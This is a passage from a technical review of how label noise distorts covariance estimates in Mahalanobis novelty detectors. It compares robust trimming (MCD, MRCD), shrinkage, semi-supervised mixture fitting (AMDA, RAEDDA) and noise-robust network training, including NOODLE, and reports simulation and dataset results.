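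The small remaining error in the variance would be the same if B were twice as far away. Hubert and colleagues explain that far outliers have no influence on the MCD mean and only a bounded, constant influence on the variances. This calculation takes the features as given, but a network trained on the same wrong labels may have moved the mislabelled units closer to the class they are labelled as.

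### More features than units

The MCD needs more kept units ($h$) than features ($p$). The deviations of $h$ units from their own mean span at most $h-1$ dimensions. Three points in three-dimensional space, for example, always lie on a plane. If $p\ge h$, every subset is therefore flat in some direction, and its scatter matrix has a determinant of zero. All subsets then tie for the minimum, and none of their scatter matrices can be inverted to compute distances.

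Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five observations per feature for accurate estimates with the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). Image networks can fall short of even the bare minimum, which is more observations than features after trimming. ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class, and trimming 25% leaves about 900, fewer than the 1,024 features of some networks. Denti and colleagues, who fit each known class separately, point out that one small class is enough to make the MCD unusable.

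Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, mend this by blending a fixed target matrix $T$ into the covariance of each subset:

$$K(H)=\rho\,T+(1-\rho)\,c_0\,S_H.$$

The MRCD estimator uses the subset $H$ for which $\det K(H)$ is smallest. It first rescales each feature by robust measures of its centre and spread. After this rescaling, the identity matrix, which has equal variances and no correlations, is a natural target. The identity matrix has some spread in every direction, so $K(H)$ does too and always has an inverse.

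The weight $\rho$ is the smallest value that keeps the largest eigenvalue of the blend at no more than 50 times the smallest. If the target is the identity and the eigenvalues of the subset's corrected covariance run from 0 to 4, the blend turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\rho+(1-\rho)\lambda$, and the ratio of largest to smallest falls to 50 at $\rho\approx0.075$. A direction in which the subset had no spread then has a variance of about 0.075. If the ratio is already below 50 without blending, $\rho$ is zero and the MRCD reduces to the MCD.

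C-steps still work, because $\rho T$ is the same for every subset and the argument about averages holds with $K$ in place of $S$. Boudt and colleagues prove this by adding $p+1$ artificial points whose covariance is $T$, so that $K(H)$ becomes the ordinary covariance of an enlarged dataset. The target makes the result depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the features can change MRCD distances, although it leaves MCD distances unchanged.

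Their simulations compare the MRCD with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which also blends the covariance with a simple target but uses every unit. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true scatter, which is zero for a perfect estimate. Each row is an average over 500 samples, each with 200 units and 200 features.

| Estimator | No outliers | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
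|---|---|---|---|
| MRCD, keeping 50% | 256 | 259 | 241 |
| MRCD, keeping 75% | 172 | 175 | 403 |
| MRCD, keeping all units | 123 | 459 | 394 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 117 | 669 | 1,163 |

Blending alone does not protect against outliers. The two estimators that use every unit are the most accurate on clean data and the least accurate with 20% outliers. Trimming protects only when the share of units discarded is at least as large as the share of outliers, so keeping 75% of the units works with 20% outliers but fails with 40%. The MRCD was not always the best robust choice. With 400 features and 20% outliers, the MRCD keeping 75% of the units had a divergence of 586, compared with 307 for another robust method, which assumes that most pairs of features are unrelated once the others are known.

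The outliers in these runs were also easier to separate than most label noise, because they lay 50 units from the mean in data where every feature had a standard deviation of 1. Trucks mislabelled as automobiles will be much closer. Trimming removes fewer of them, but they also distort the estimates less. With 12% wrong labels and a gap of two standard deviations between the class means, the variance rises only from 1 to 1.42.

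### How much to trim

The ten-unit class shows the cost of trimming too little. The standard deviations below include the consistency factor but no reweighting.

| Units kept | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of 19 | Distance of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Discarding one unit when two are mislabelled helps very little. The fit leaves out the unit at 21 but keeps the unit at 19, which inflates the scatter so much that neither unit stands out as an outlier. Reweighting can't help in this case, because both units lie within the cut-off of 2.24 and it would include them both.

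Trimming too much wastes good data. Statisticians measure this loss by *efficiency*. An estimator with 50% efficiency needs twice as many units to match the precision of the ordinary estimate on clean Gaussian data. For variances, Hubert and colleagues report that keeping half the units gives an efficiency of 6% with two features, which means about 17 times as much data is needed, and 20.5% with ten features. Keeping 75% raises these figures to 26.2% and 45.9%. Keeping half and then reweighting raises them further, to 45.5% and 82%, without lowering the breakdown point. Heavy trimming followed by reweighting is therefore a reasonable choice when the noise rate is unknown.

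A rare but genuine part of a class poses a harder problem, because a robust estimator can't distinguish it from a group of mislabelled examples with the same features. Suppose a tenth of the automobiles in a training set are open-top models, which lie five standard deviations from the rest in a space of two features. Under the ordinary estimates, the centre of this group is 2.5 standard deviations from the class mean, inside the cut-off of 2.7. A robust fit with 25% trimming excludes the group, even after reweighting, and puts it nearly five standard deviations away. The detector would then report most open-top cars as novel.

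Only outside information can separate the two cases. Rousseeuw recommends running the ordinary and robust fits side by side. The ordinary fit is safe if the two agree; otherwise, the robust distances show which units are responsible, and someone can inspect them. For a class with a few dozen discarded images, this is quick and takes much less work than checking every label.

The data can also guide the choice of $h$. Boudt and colleagues recommend keeping 75% by default, but they also fit the MRCD at a range of subset sizes and look for a sudden change in the estimates. They tried this on the infrared spectra of 39 gasoline samples, six of which contained added ethanol. The MCD could not be used because there were 226 wavelengths per sample. The estimates changed sharply when the subset grew from 33 to 34, the point at which it had to include an ethanol sample. With $h=33$, the robust distances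 identified exactly those six. In the ten-unit class, the variance of the best subset also jumps, from 7.1 with eight units to 26.1 with nine.

The signal isn't always so clear. In data on murder rates and 25 other characteristics of the 50 US states, the determinant indicated one outlier, while the change in the scatter matrix indicated four. The analysis used a cautious $h=44$. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) selects the subset size by how stable the results are. Label errors spread over many neighbouring classes may produce no jump, because each extra unit is only slightly less compatible than the one before.

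Noise rates also differ between classes, so a single trimming level may suit none of them. Wei and colleagues found that trucks and automobiles were confused at rates of about 25% to 30%. At those rates, the default trimming level of 25% would be too low for those two classes and higher than necessary for most others. Denti and colleagues allow each class its own subset size, but use the same size throughout because the information needed to set them separately is rarely available. A small sample of checked labels from each class could provide it.

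### When wrong labels form a compact cluster

If more than half the units labelled A come from B, the most compact half may describe B, and no robust method can detect the wrong label from the measurements alone. A mislabelled minority can also determine the fit if it is compact enough, and this becomes easier as the number of features grows.

Suppose 40% of the units in a class are mislabelled and come from a cluster 20 standard deviations away, whose spread is half that of the genuine units in every direction. The MCD keeps half the units, which should be enough to resist 40% contamination. That half can consist of genuine units only, or of the whole cluster plus a few genuine units. The table compares the best all-genuine subset with a subset that contains the whole cluster and a random sixth of the genuine units.

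| Features | Determinant, genuine units only | Determinant, cluster plus some genuine units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.017 |

With two features, the long gap between the groups makes the mixed subset's ellipsoid far too large for the MCD to choose. With ten, the gap still stretches the ellipsoid in one direction, but the cluster's smaller spread shrinks it in the other nine. The MCD therefore chooses the mixed subset and places the mean of A close to the wrong class. This doesn't contradict the breakdown point, because the MCD would not choose the mixed subset if the cluster were far enough away. The error is large but finite, which is consistent with Rousseeuw's warning.

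Mislabeled near-duplicate images could form such a cluster. Uniform noise is less dangerous, even at 40%, because it draws only a few units from each of many classes, and these don't form a compact group. Starting FAST-MCD from more random draws won't help, because the mixed subset does have the smaller determinant. Reducing the number of features before trimming might help.

### Robust covariance in recent detectors

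Recent Mahalanobis detectors mostly protect their covariance estimates against numerical instability, not label noise. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, lists sensitivity to covariance estimation as a main limitation of its Mahalanobis detector. It adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix when the matrix is close to singular. *COMBOOD* (2026) also adds a constant, and a larger constant brings the score closer to ordinary straight-line distance. *MahaVar* keeps the standard pooled covariance. Mahalanobis++ rescales the features to length one and then, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it, fits the means and shared covariance without trimming. Guo and colleagues address outlying training features, but their correction leaves them in the estimate.

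Adding a constant to the diagonal does not correct for wrong labels. In the two-dimensional example with 12% noise, adding 1 raises the inflated variance from 14.5 to 15.5. The new class's distance from A then falls from 1.13 to 1.09, which is a slightly worse estimate of the true distance, 5.66.

One earlier detector does use trimming. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) compresses a text classifier's features to fewer dimensions, fits the MCD to the training set, and flags inputs with low likelihood under that fit. The compression also eases the shortage of units per feature. But the detector looks for texts altered to fool the classifier, not new classes.

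*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) uses covariance estimators described as robust to help chatbots and voice assistants notice requests of an unknown kind. The word "robust" can mislead here, because the paper addresses small samples, not wrong labels. There were as few as five examples of each kind of request, or *intent*, and a language model gave each request 768 features.

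With so few examples, the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives no weight to directions in which the training examples did not vary, so a request that is unusual only in those directions looks familiar. An experiment with a fixed model, trained on five examples per intent, confirmed that the covariance was at fault. The model's AUROC was 85.0% with a covariance from 60 examples and 98.9% with one from about 30,000, so its features could already separate known from unknown requests.

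Their best remedy overall was shrinkage, which used 90% of the estimated covariance plus 10% of a matrix with equal variances and no correlations. The table gives the average AUROC over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Examples per intent | Examples in total | Plain covariance | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse intents | 5 | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% |
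| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The gain is largest where data are scarcest and disappears once there are about twice as many examples as features. On CLINC150 with five examples per intent, the energy score reached 95.0%, slightly better than shrinkage. Setting all correlations to zero worked almost as well as shrinkage on most of the datasets, which suggests that with so few examples the estimated correlations were mainly noise.

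None of this makes the estimate resistant to label errors. In the two-dimensional example, the same 10% shrinkage moves the new class only from 1.13 standard deviations to 1.16. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage performed about as well as the fixed 10% in the few-shot tests, but it did worst of the estimators in the simulations by Boudt and colleagues once a fifth of the data were outliers.

A detector with few examples may need both kinds of protection. In a class of five, one wrong label is 20% contamination and moves the class mean a fifth of the way towards another class. The MRCD combines trimming with shrinkage and can be computed at any sample size, but discarding one example from every class of five would remove a fifth of the data from correctly labelled classes. Talur and colleagues did not test wrong labels, so their results don't show whether the benefit of trimming would outweigh the lost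 data.

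## The case for letting unlabelled test data correct the known classes

A robust estimator can discard suspect training units but can't replace them. Advocates of a second remedy look for replacements in the test set. Test units have no labels, so they can't be mislabelled. If they form a tight cluster at the true position of a class, that is evidence against a training estimate that puts the class elsewhere.

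Theory gives the idea some support. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) derives the best accuracy any method can reach with labelled data, unlabelled data or both. When the clusters are well separated, a method that ignores the labels does roughly as well as one that uses them. Novelty detection still needs some labels, because clusters show where the groups lie but not which of them are already known. These labels can be quite inaccurate, though. If 88 of the 100 units labelled A fall in one cluster, that cluster is almost certainly A.

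### One likelihood for both sets

Bouveyron (2014), in *Adaptive Mixture Discriminant Analysis for Supervised Learning with Unobserved Classes*, built a detector on this idea, known as AMDA. It describes the data as a mixture of $J$ known classes and $H$ hidden ones, all Gaussian, and chooses the shares, means and scatters that maximise

$$\ell=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\big[\pi_{l_n}\phi(x_n\mid\mu_{l_n},\Sigma_{l_n})\big]+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\Big[\sum_{g=1}^{J+H}\pi_g\,\phi(y_m\mid\mu_g,\Sigma_g)\Big].$$

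The first sum covers the $N$ training units, and each unit $x_n$ counts only towards the class given by its label $l_n$. The second sum covers the $M$ test units $y_m$, which may belong to any class, known or hidden.

AMDA maximises this with the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes $z_{mg}$, the posterior probability that test unit $m$ belongs to class $g$ under the current estimates. The maximisation step then updates the estimates, counting each test unit towards a class in proportion to that probability. For a known class, the new mean is

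$$\hat\mu_g=\frac{\sum_{n:\,l_n=g}x_n+\sum_m z_{mg}\,y_m}{n_g+\sum_m z_{mg}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training units with label $g$. A hidden class has no training units, so only the second sum in each line applies.

Fitting both sets together is called *transductive* fitting. AMDA also has an *inductive* version, which estimates the known classes from the training set alone, then holds their means and scatters fixed while it searches the test data for hidden classes. In *Unobserved classes and extra variables in high-dimensional discriminant analysis*, Fop, Mattei and colleagues (2022) recommend the inductive version for streaming data, because the user can store the estimates and discard the training set. But the inductive version uses test data only to find new classes, whereas transductive fitting also uses them to correct the known classes.

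Even then, test data only dilute the wrong labels, because a mislabelled unit keeps its full weight in the first sum however many test units are added. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, 12 of every 100 units labelled A came from B. If the test set adds 300 genuine A units and the model assigns them all to A, the contamination of A falls from 12% to 3%. The centre of the new class is then 2.45 standard deviations from A, still inside the cut-off of 2.7. Adding about 500 genuine A units instead would lower the contamination to 2% and put the centre just outside the cut-off.

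### Trimming both sets

Cappozzo and colleagues add trimming to AMDA and call the result RAEDDA (robust and adaptive eigenvalue decomposition discriminant analysis). They multiply each term of the likelihood by an indicator, $\zeta_n$ for training units and $\eta_m$ for test units, which is 1 if the fit keeps the unit and 0 if it trims it:

$$\ell_{\text{trim}}=\sum_{n}\zeta_n\log\big[\pi_{l_n}\phi(x_n\mid\mu_{l_n},\Sigma_{l_n})\big]+\sum_{m}\eta_m\log\Big[\sum_{g}\pi_g\,\phi(y_m\mid\mu_g,\Sigma_g)\Big].$$

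The user sets two trimming levels, $\alpha_l$ for the labelled training set and $\alpha_u$ for the unlabelled test set. Before each expectation step, a concentration step like the one in FAST-MCD ranks the units by how well they fit the current estimates and trims those that fit worst. Trimmed units can return in a later round if they fit the new estimates better.

RAEDDA ranks training units for trimming by their density under the class on their label, and test units by their density under the whole mixture. A training unit at (4, 4), the centre of B, with the label A has a density of about $10^{-29}$ under class A's true distribution, so it is among the first to be trimmed. An unlabelled unit at the same point fits the mixture well and is kept. Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2019), in *A robust approach to model-based classification based on trimming and constraints*, explain that the training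 criterion leaves out the class share $\pi_g$ because, with it included, a high trimming level could delete a small class entirely.

RAEDDA trims a fraction of the whole training set, whereas the MCD trims each class separately. A class with many wrong labels can therefore lose more units than a clean one, which helps when noise rates differ. But wide classes also lose more, because their densities are lower. With two features and two clean classes of equal size, one with four times the variance of the other in every direction, trimming 10% of all units removes 4% of the compact class and 16% of the wide one.

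EM finds only a local maximum, so its starting values matter. RAEDDA starts the known classes from a robust fit to the training set alone and the hidden classes from small random draws, which it repeats to reduce the risk of a poor solution.

### False classes made of two points

The likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no upper limit, because a hidden class centred on a single test unit can shrink towards zero width, and its density at that unit then grows without bound. RAEDDA prevents this by limiting the variances of the classes along their main axes, which are the eigenvalues of their scatter matrices. The largest eigenvalue across all classes may be at most $c$ times the smallest.

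The limit also prevents less extreme errors. Cappozzo and colleagues generated 300 training and 300 test units from the same three classes, with no contamination and no hidden class. With $c=10$, RAEDDA correctly found no hidden class. With $c=10^{10}$, which is practically no limit, it found one made up of two test units that happened to lie close together. This wrong solution fit the data better than the correct one, with a log-likelihood 71 higher.

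By default, $c$ is the ratio found among the known classes, which assumes that new classes will not differ more in spread than known ones do. That assumption can be wrong. If the variances of the known classes range from 0.1 to 1.9, the default is 19, and RAEDDA can't give a batch of nearly identical new items its true variance of 0.01.

To choose the number of hidden classes, RAEDDA fits the model with none, one, two and so on, and keeps the version with the highest value of

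$$\text{RBIC}=2\,\ell_{\text{trim}}-v\log n^*,$$

where $n^*$ is the number of units kept and $v$ is roughly the number of free parameters. This is a trimmed form of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The same score selects among 14 patterns for the scatters, which differ in whether the classes share their volume, shape or orientation. Cappozzo and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory yet supports trimmed criteria of this kind.

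### Does the test set help?

The most direct test is a simulation by Cappozzo and colleagues with three classes, none of them hidden, 200 training units and 400 test units. They contaminated up to a quarter of the training set. Half of the contaminated units had wrong labels and half were scattered outliers. The four classifiers they compared differed in whether they used test data and whether they trimmed, with $\alpha_l$ kept at 15% and $\alpha_u$ at 5% throughout. The table gives the average share of test units misclassified over 1,000 runs.

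| Bad training units | Training set only, no trimming | Both sets, no trimming | Training set only, trimmed | Both sets, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 7.9% | 14.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 11.2% | 18.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Without trimming, the test data made the errors worse. The estimate of a contaminated class is too wide, so the model assigns it test units that belong to neighbouring classes. The next maximisation step then fits the class to those units too, which reinforces the error. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman, 2003) showed that unlabelled data can worsen a model's bias and raise its error, even where more labelled data would lower that error. With trimming, the test data helped slightly at most noise rates, but nearly all the improvement came from the trimming.

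The benefit was larger on real data with few labels. The same paper used infrared measurements of 530 samples of Irish honey, some pure and some diluted with beet sucrose or dextrose syrup. In the training set, a tenth of the beet sucrose samples were wrongly labelled "pure". When half of all the samples had labels, adding the test data to the trimmed classifier reduced its error from 5.0% to 2.9%. When only a tenth had labels, the error fell from 12.1% to 5.3%, and the share of wrong labels that the classifier trimmed rose from 47% to 73%, though there was only about one wrong label in each of the 50 random splits. AdaBoost, a standard classifier with no protection against noise, had an error of 5.8% when a tenth of the samples had labels.

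Test data also helped the *untrimmed* classifier when only a tenth of the honey samples had labels, cutting its error from 24.0% to 12.6%, the opposite of the simulation result. A likely reason is that 53 training samples are too few to estimate three classes with ten features each, so the extra data reduced random error by more than the wrong labels increased bias.

In *Supervised learning in presence of outliers, label noise and unobserved classes*, Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2019) then made dextrose syrup a hidden class, present only in the test set. Again, a tenth of the beet sucrose samples in the training set were mislabelled "pure". These 6 samples were 4% of the 151 with that label. The results were scored with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups found match the true ones exactly and about 0 when the match is no better than chance.

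| Method | Transductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|
| AMDA (no trimming) | 0.633 | 0.451 |
| RAEDDA (trimming) | 0.843 | 0.831 |

Here the test data did correct the known classes. AMDA scored much higher when it could revise them than when it held them fixed. But trimming helped more. RAEDDA removed the wrong labels 99.7% of the time, and transductive fitting then added only 0.012. A standard classifier that can't report new classes scored 0.321.

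### Outliers among the test data

Unlabelled test units can't be mislabelled, but their measurements can still be wrong. Cappozzo and colleagues simulated this with two known classes and one hidden class in six dimensions. In the most contaminated setting, the 600 training units included 30 with wrong labels and 30 outliers, and the test set had 120 outliers. They varied the shapes and overlap of the classes and ran each combination 1,000 times.

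Both versions of RAEDDA found most of the wrong labels at every noise level, though slightly fewer where the classes overlapped. When the classes had simple shapes, AMDA appeared to find the hidden class at least as well as RAEDDA, but it had merged the outliers and the new class into one large group. RAEDDA separated the two even in runs with 120 outliers and only 60 new units. AMDA, especially its transductive version, did much worse in the two settings with the most complicated shapes. Two other novelty detectors failed once the training set contained even a few bad units, though they may have been at a disadvantage because four of the six features didn't help to separate the classes.

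These results depend on trimming enough. When Cappozzo and colleagues halved the trimming levels, RAEDDA performed far worse and more often reported a second hidden class that didn't exist. The inductive version made this error more often.

Trimming the test set risks discarding a new class. The fit trims the units with the lowest density under the mixture, which are outliers if the model has already found every class but may otherwise belong to the new one. With 1,000 test units and $\alpha_u$ at 5%, the fit can discard up to 50 units, enough to remove a small new class. Repeated random starts reduce this risk, since one of them may place a hidden component on the new class before the fit trims it.

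### Grapes and musts

Cappozzo and colleagues also tested RAEDDA on wine grapes, using the bacteria on them to identify their origin. The first dataset has 15 samples from each of three regions: northern Italy, the Italian Alps and northern Spain. A robust method reduced 836 bacterial measurements to two features. In one experiment, the training set had 24 Italian samples, including two from northern Italy that were labelled as Alpine, and Spain was the hidden class. In another, the training set had 14 samples labelled as northern Italian, two of which were really Alpine, and the other two regions were hidden.

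The second dataset has 239 samples of must (crushed grapes) from California, with ten features. The training set had 80 samples of Chardonnay, 70 of Cabernet Sauvignon, and four of a third variety, Dolce, that were mislabelled as Cabernet. Dolce was the hidden class, so these four were open-set noise.

| Experiment | Fitting | New units recognised as new | Known units called new | Test units in the right group |
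|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapes, one new region | Transductive | 14 of 15 | 2 of 6 | 18 of 21 |
| | Inductive | 14 of 15 | 1 of 6 | 19 of 21 |
| Grapes, two new regions | Transductive | 26 of 28 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 31 |
| | Inductive | 27 of 28 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 31 |
| Musts, one new variety | Transductive | 22 of 22 | 4 of 63 | 68 of 85 |
| | Inductive | 22 of 22 | 3 of 63 | 72 of 85 |

RAEDDA chose the correct number of hidden classes every time. The inductive version, which does not let test data correct the known classes, did slightly better than the transductive version in all three experiments. In the first grape experiment, it also found both wrong labels, while the transductive version found one. These differences amount to a few samples in a single split of each dataset, so they are only weak evidence against transductive fitting, but they do not support it.

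The trimming levels also allowed RAEDDA to trim exactly as many training units as had wrong labels, two in the first grape experiment and four in the must experiment. A user who doesn't know the noise rate would rarely choose the level so accurately.

Cappozzo and colleagues attribute part of the inductive version's advantage to its reuse of trimmed training units. It removes their labels and adds the units to the test set before searching for hidden classes, whereas the transductive version leaves them out. The four mislabelled Dolce samples thus helped to define the Dolce class, which was estimated from 26 samples instead of 22.

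### When a known class swallows a new one

A fit that can adjust a known class to its test units can also stretch that class over a new class nearby. Consider a class A with 100 correctly labelled training units and 100 test units, and a new class with 30 test units. Both have two features and a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means are three standard deviations apart. If A can adapt, the fit can cover both groups by doubling A's variance along the line between them, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 81 nats. If A is fixed at its true mean and scatter, covering the 30 new units with A lowers it by 135 nats. A separate component for the new class therefore improves the fit more when A is fixed. Under the ordinary BIC, a transductive fit needs a gap of a little over three standard deviations before it adds that component, while an inductive fit needs a gap of less than two.

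The class shares make the problem worse because the joint likelihood assumes that the training and test sets contain the classes in the same proportions, but the training set has no units labelled as new. In the must data, Dolce made up 26% of the test set but only 9% of the two sets combined, and the transductive estimate of its share is close to 9%. An input with equal density under Dolce and under the known classes would have a posterior probability of novelty of about 9% instead of 26%. The inductive version avoids this by estimating the share of each hidden class from the test set, including any training units returned to that set.

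Holding the estimates for the known classes fixed is safe only if they are good. Otherwise, test units from those classes can be assigned to a hidden component. In simulations by Denti and colleagues with 12% label noise, inductive AMDA greatly overestimated the amount of novelty. RAEDDA addresses this by trimming the training set before fixing the estimates, but if the labels were already clean, it wrongly classifies a few extreme members of the known classes as new.

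A small new class can go unnoticed in either version. With ten features, one more class in the must model adds about 57 parameters to a transductive fit, which lowers the RBIC by about 310 points. Dolce fitted its own component so much better that the RBIC still rose from 8,040 to 8,464. At the same gain per unit, a class about 40% as large as Dolce would have left the RBIC roughly unchanged. Known classes with few test units have a similar problem, because there is little data to correct them with. In both grape experiments, the test set had only three samples from northern Italy, and the transductive version assigned two of them to a hidden class.

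## The case for retraining the network's features to resist label noise

Robust estimation and correction by test data both treat the measurements as fixed. This is reasonable for the infrared spectrum of a honey sample, which doesn't depend on the sample's label. But a neural network learns its features from the labels. Supporters of noise-resistant training therefore argue that better estimates of the mean and scatter come too late, because once training has moved a mislabelled truck into the automobile cluster, trimming can't identify it as an outlier.

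Wrong labels can also spoil the features of images the network has never seen, as *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) explains. A network tends to give similar images similar features, so it can fit random label errors only by placing similar images far apart. This makes its features less consistent in general, and the class clusters of test images spread out. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of classes from four image collections, at noise levels from 2.5% to 40%. With cross-entropy, the standard training loss, the relative spread of the test clusters grew roughly in proportion to how much the network had memorised, until memorisation became large. Wider clusters leave less empty space, which makes a new class harder to distinguish.

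### Correcting the loss

Cross-entropy is $-\log p_{\tilde y}$, where $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label $\tilde y$. *Forward correction* instead treats the network's output as a prediction of the true class, and uses the transition matrix $T$ to work out which label an annotator would probably have recorded:

$$\ell(x,\tilde y)=-\log\sum_i p_i(x)\,T_{i\tilde y}.$$

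Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of automobiles as trucks and 30% of trucks as automobiles. The network gives a photograph labelled "truck" a 90% chance of being an automobile. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. Under forward correction, the chance of a "truck" label is $0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7=0.34$, so the loss is 1.08. Over many similar photographs of automobiles, 30% of them labelled "truck", cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts 70% automobile, whereas the corrected loss is lowest when it correctly predicts 100%.

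*Backward correction* uses the inverse of the matrix instead. In this example, the corrected loss for a photograph labelled "truck" is 1.75 times the loss for "truck" minus 0.75 times the loss for "automobile". Feng, Zhi and colleagues left this method out of their main analysis in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) because such negative weights make training unstable.

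Forward correction relies on averages over many similar images, but a large network can fit each image separately. For a single photograph labelled "truck", the corrected loss is 1.20 if the network is certain it shows an automobile and 0.36 if it is certain it shows a truck, so memorising the label still gives the better fit when the label is wrong. Feng and colleagues gave networks the exact transition matrix and trained them for a long time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training, then fell back to the same level. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) also found that a network given the true matrix memorised wrong labels, even with only 20% uniform noise. Correction is particularly unreliable on rare inputs. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that it fails with substantial probability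 on inputs that appear only a few times in the training data.

In practice, the matrix is also unknown, and the network must learn it along with its other parameters. The matrix has 90 free entries for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

### Robust losses and sample selection

A robust loss needs no matrix. The mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label is $L_{\tilde y}=2(1-p_{\tilde y})$. Summed over all $K$ possible labels, it always comes to $C=2(K-1)$, whatever the network predicts. Under uniform noise at rate $\epsilon$, the expected loss for an input of true class $y$ is therefore

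$$(1-\epsilon)L_y+\frac{\epsilon}{K-1}(C-L_y)=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon K}{K-1}\Big)L_y+\text{constant}.$$

The noise rescales the loss but doesn't change which prediction minimises it, provided that fewer than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels are wrong. With ten classes that limit is 90%.

The drawback of mean absolute error is slow learning. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of 1%, cross-entropy raises that label's logit with a gradient of 0.99, and mean absolute error with a gradient of only 0.02. The small gradient protects against wrong labels, but it also makes difficult images with correct labels hard to learn. *Generalised cross-entropy* (GCE), $(1-p_{\tilde y}^q)/q$, is a compromise between the two losses. At $q=0.7$, the setting that *GAMR* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses, the gradient is 0.04. *Symmetric cross-entropy* (SCE) also combines the two losses.

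*Sample selection* relies on the fact that networks usually fit the regular pattern of correct labels before they memorise exceptions, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. DivideMix, a popular method, fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the losses, keeps the labels of the low-loss group and uses the other images without their labels. Co-teaching trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other. Selection resembles trimming and shares its main weakness, since unusual but correctly labelled images also have high losses. It also depends on the classifier that supplies the losses, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that good training settings are crucial for finding the wrong labels.

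### Accurate predictions from poor features

Most of these methods aim to correct the predicted probabilities, which a distance score doesn't use. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the logits are weighted sums of the features. With ten classes there are nine independent differences, so at most nine directions in the feature space affect the prediction. If the network has 512 features, they can vary in the other 503 directions without changing any probability, but all of those directions count towards the distance to the nearest training example. Al Azad and Ibrahim similarly argue that loss correction acts on the softmax outputs, while distance-based detection needs good features.

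Mao and colleagues studied familiar images that the network misclassifies. When DivideMix trained on noisy instead of clean labels, it made fewer mistakes, but the mistakes became harder to tell from unfamiliar images. The AUROC for separating the two fell from about 71% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Mao and colleagues argue that noisy training pushes low-confidence mistakes towards the boundaries between classes, where features of unfamiliar images also tend to lie. However, their breakdown of these errors is flawed, because it implies that about two-thirds of CIFAR-100 test images were misclassified at 50% noise, although no method in their benchmark got more than 42% wrong.

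Targeting the features during training doesn't guarantee good novelty scores either. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, RRL, which regularises the geometry of the feature space to make it insensitive to label noise, reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise. But its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 48.3% when they resembled the training data and 51.1% when they didn't. On Food-101N, a set of food pictures with real label errors, RRL had the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest AUROC (97.7%).

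### How NOODLE works

Al Azad and Ibrahim call their method NOODLE (Noise-robust Out-Of-Distribution Learning). Its penalty on the features rests on a simple observation about clean data. If ten classes form tight clusters, their features lie close to ten mean vectors, which span at most ten dimensions. Features that stray outside such a small subspace are then a sign that something is wrong. Training repeats the following steps:

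1. Take a batch of images (64 for the ten-class datasets), compute their features and scale each feature vector to length one.
2. Find the $K$ directions that account for most of the batch. NOODLE starts from $K$ random directions, repeatedly multiplies them by the feature matrix and its transpose, and makes them perpendicular again each time. The result is a matrix $Q$ with one direction per column.
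3. Split each feature vector $h_n$ into its projection onto the subspace, $QQ^\top h_n$, and a residual, $r_n=h_n-QQ^\top h_n$.
4. Update the network, and the transition matrix if the loss uses one, to reduce
$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{corrected}}+\lambda\sum_n\lVert r_n\rVert.$$

The penalty adds up the lengths of the residuals without squaring them. Two images with residuals of 0.5 therefore add as much to the penalty as one image with a residual of 1 and another with none. With squaring, the second pair would add twice as much as the first. As a result, NOODLE can leave a few images that don't fit outside the subspace while it moves the rest into it.

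With 100 classes, setting the subspace's rank to the number of classes would leave no residual to penalise in a batch of 64, because 64 vectors can't span more than 64 dimensions. When there are many classes, Al Azad and Ibrahim suggest using the number of broader categories instead.

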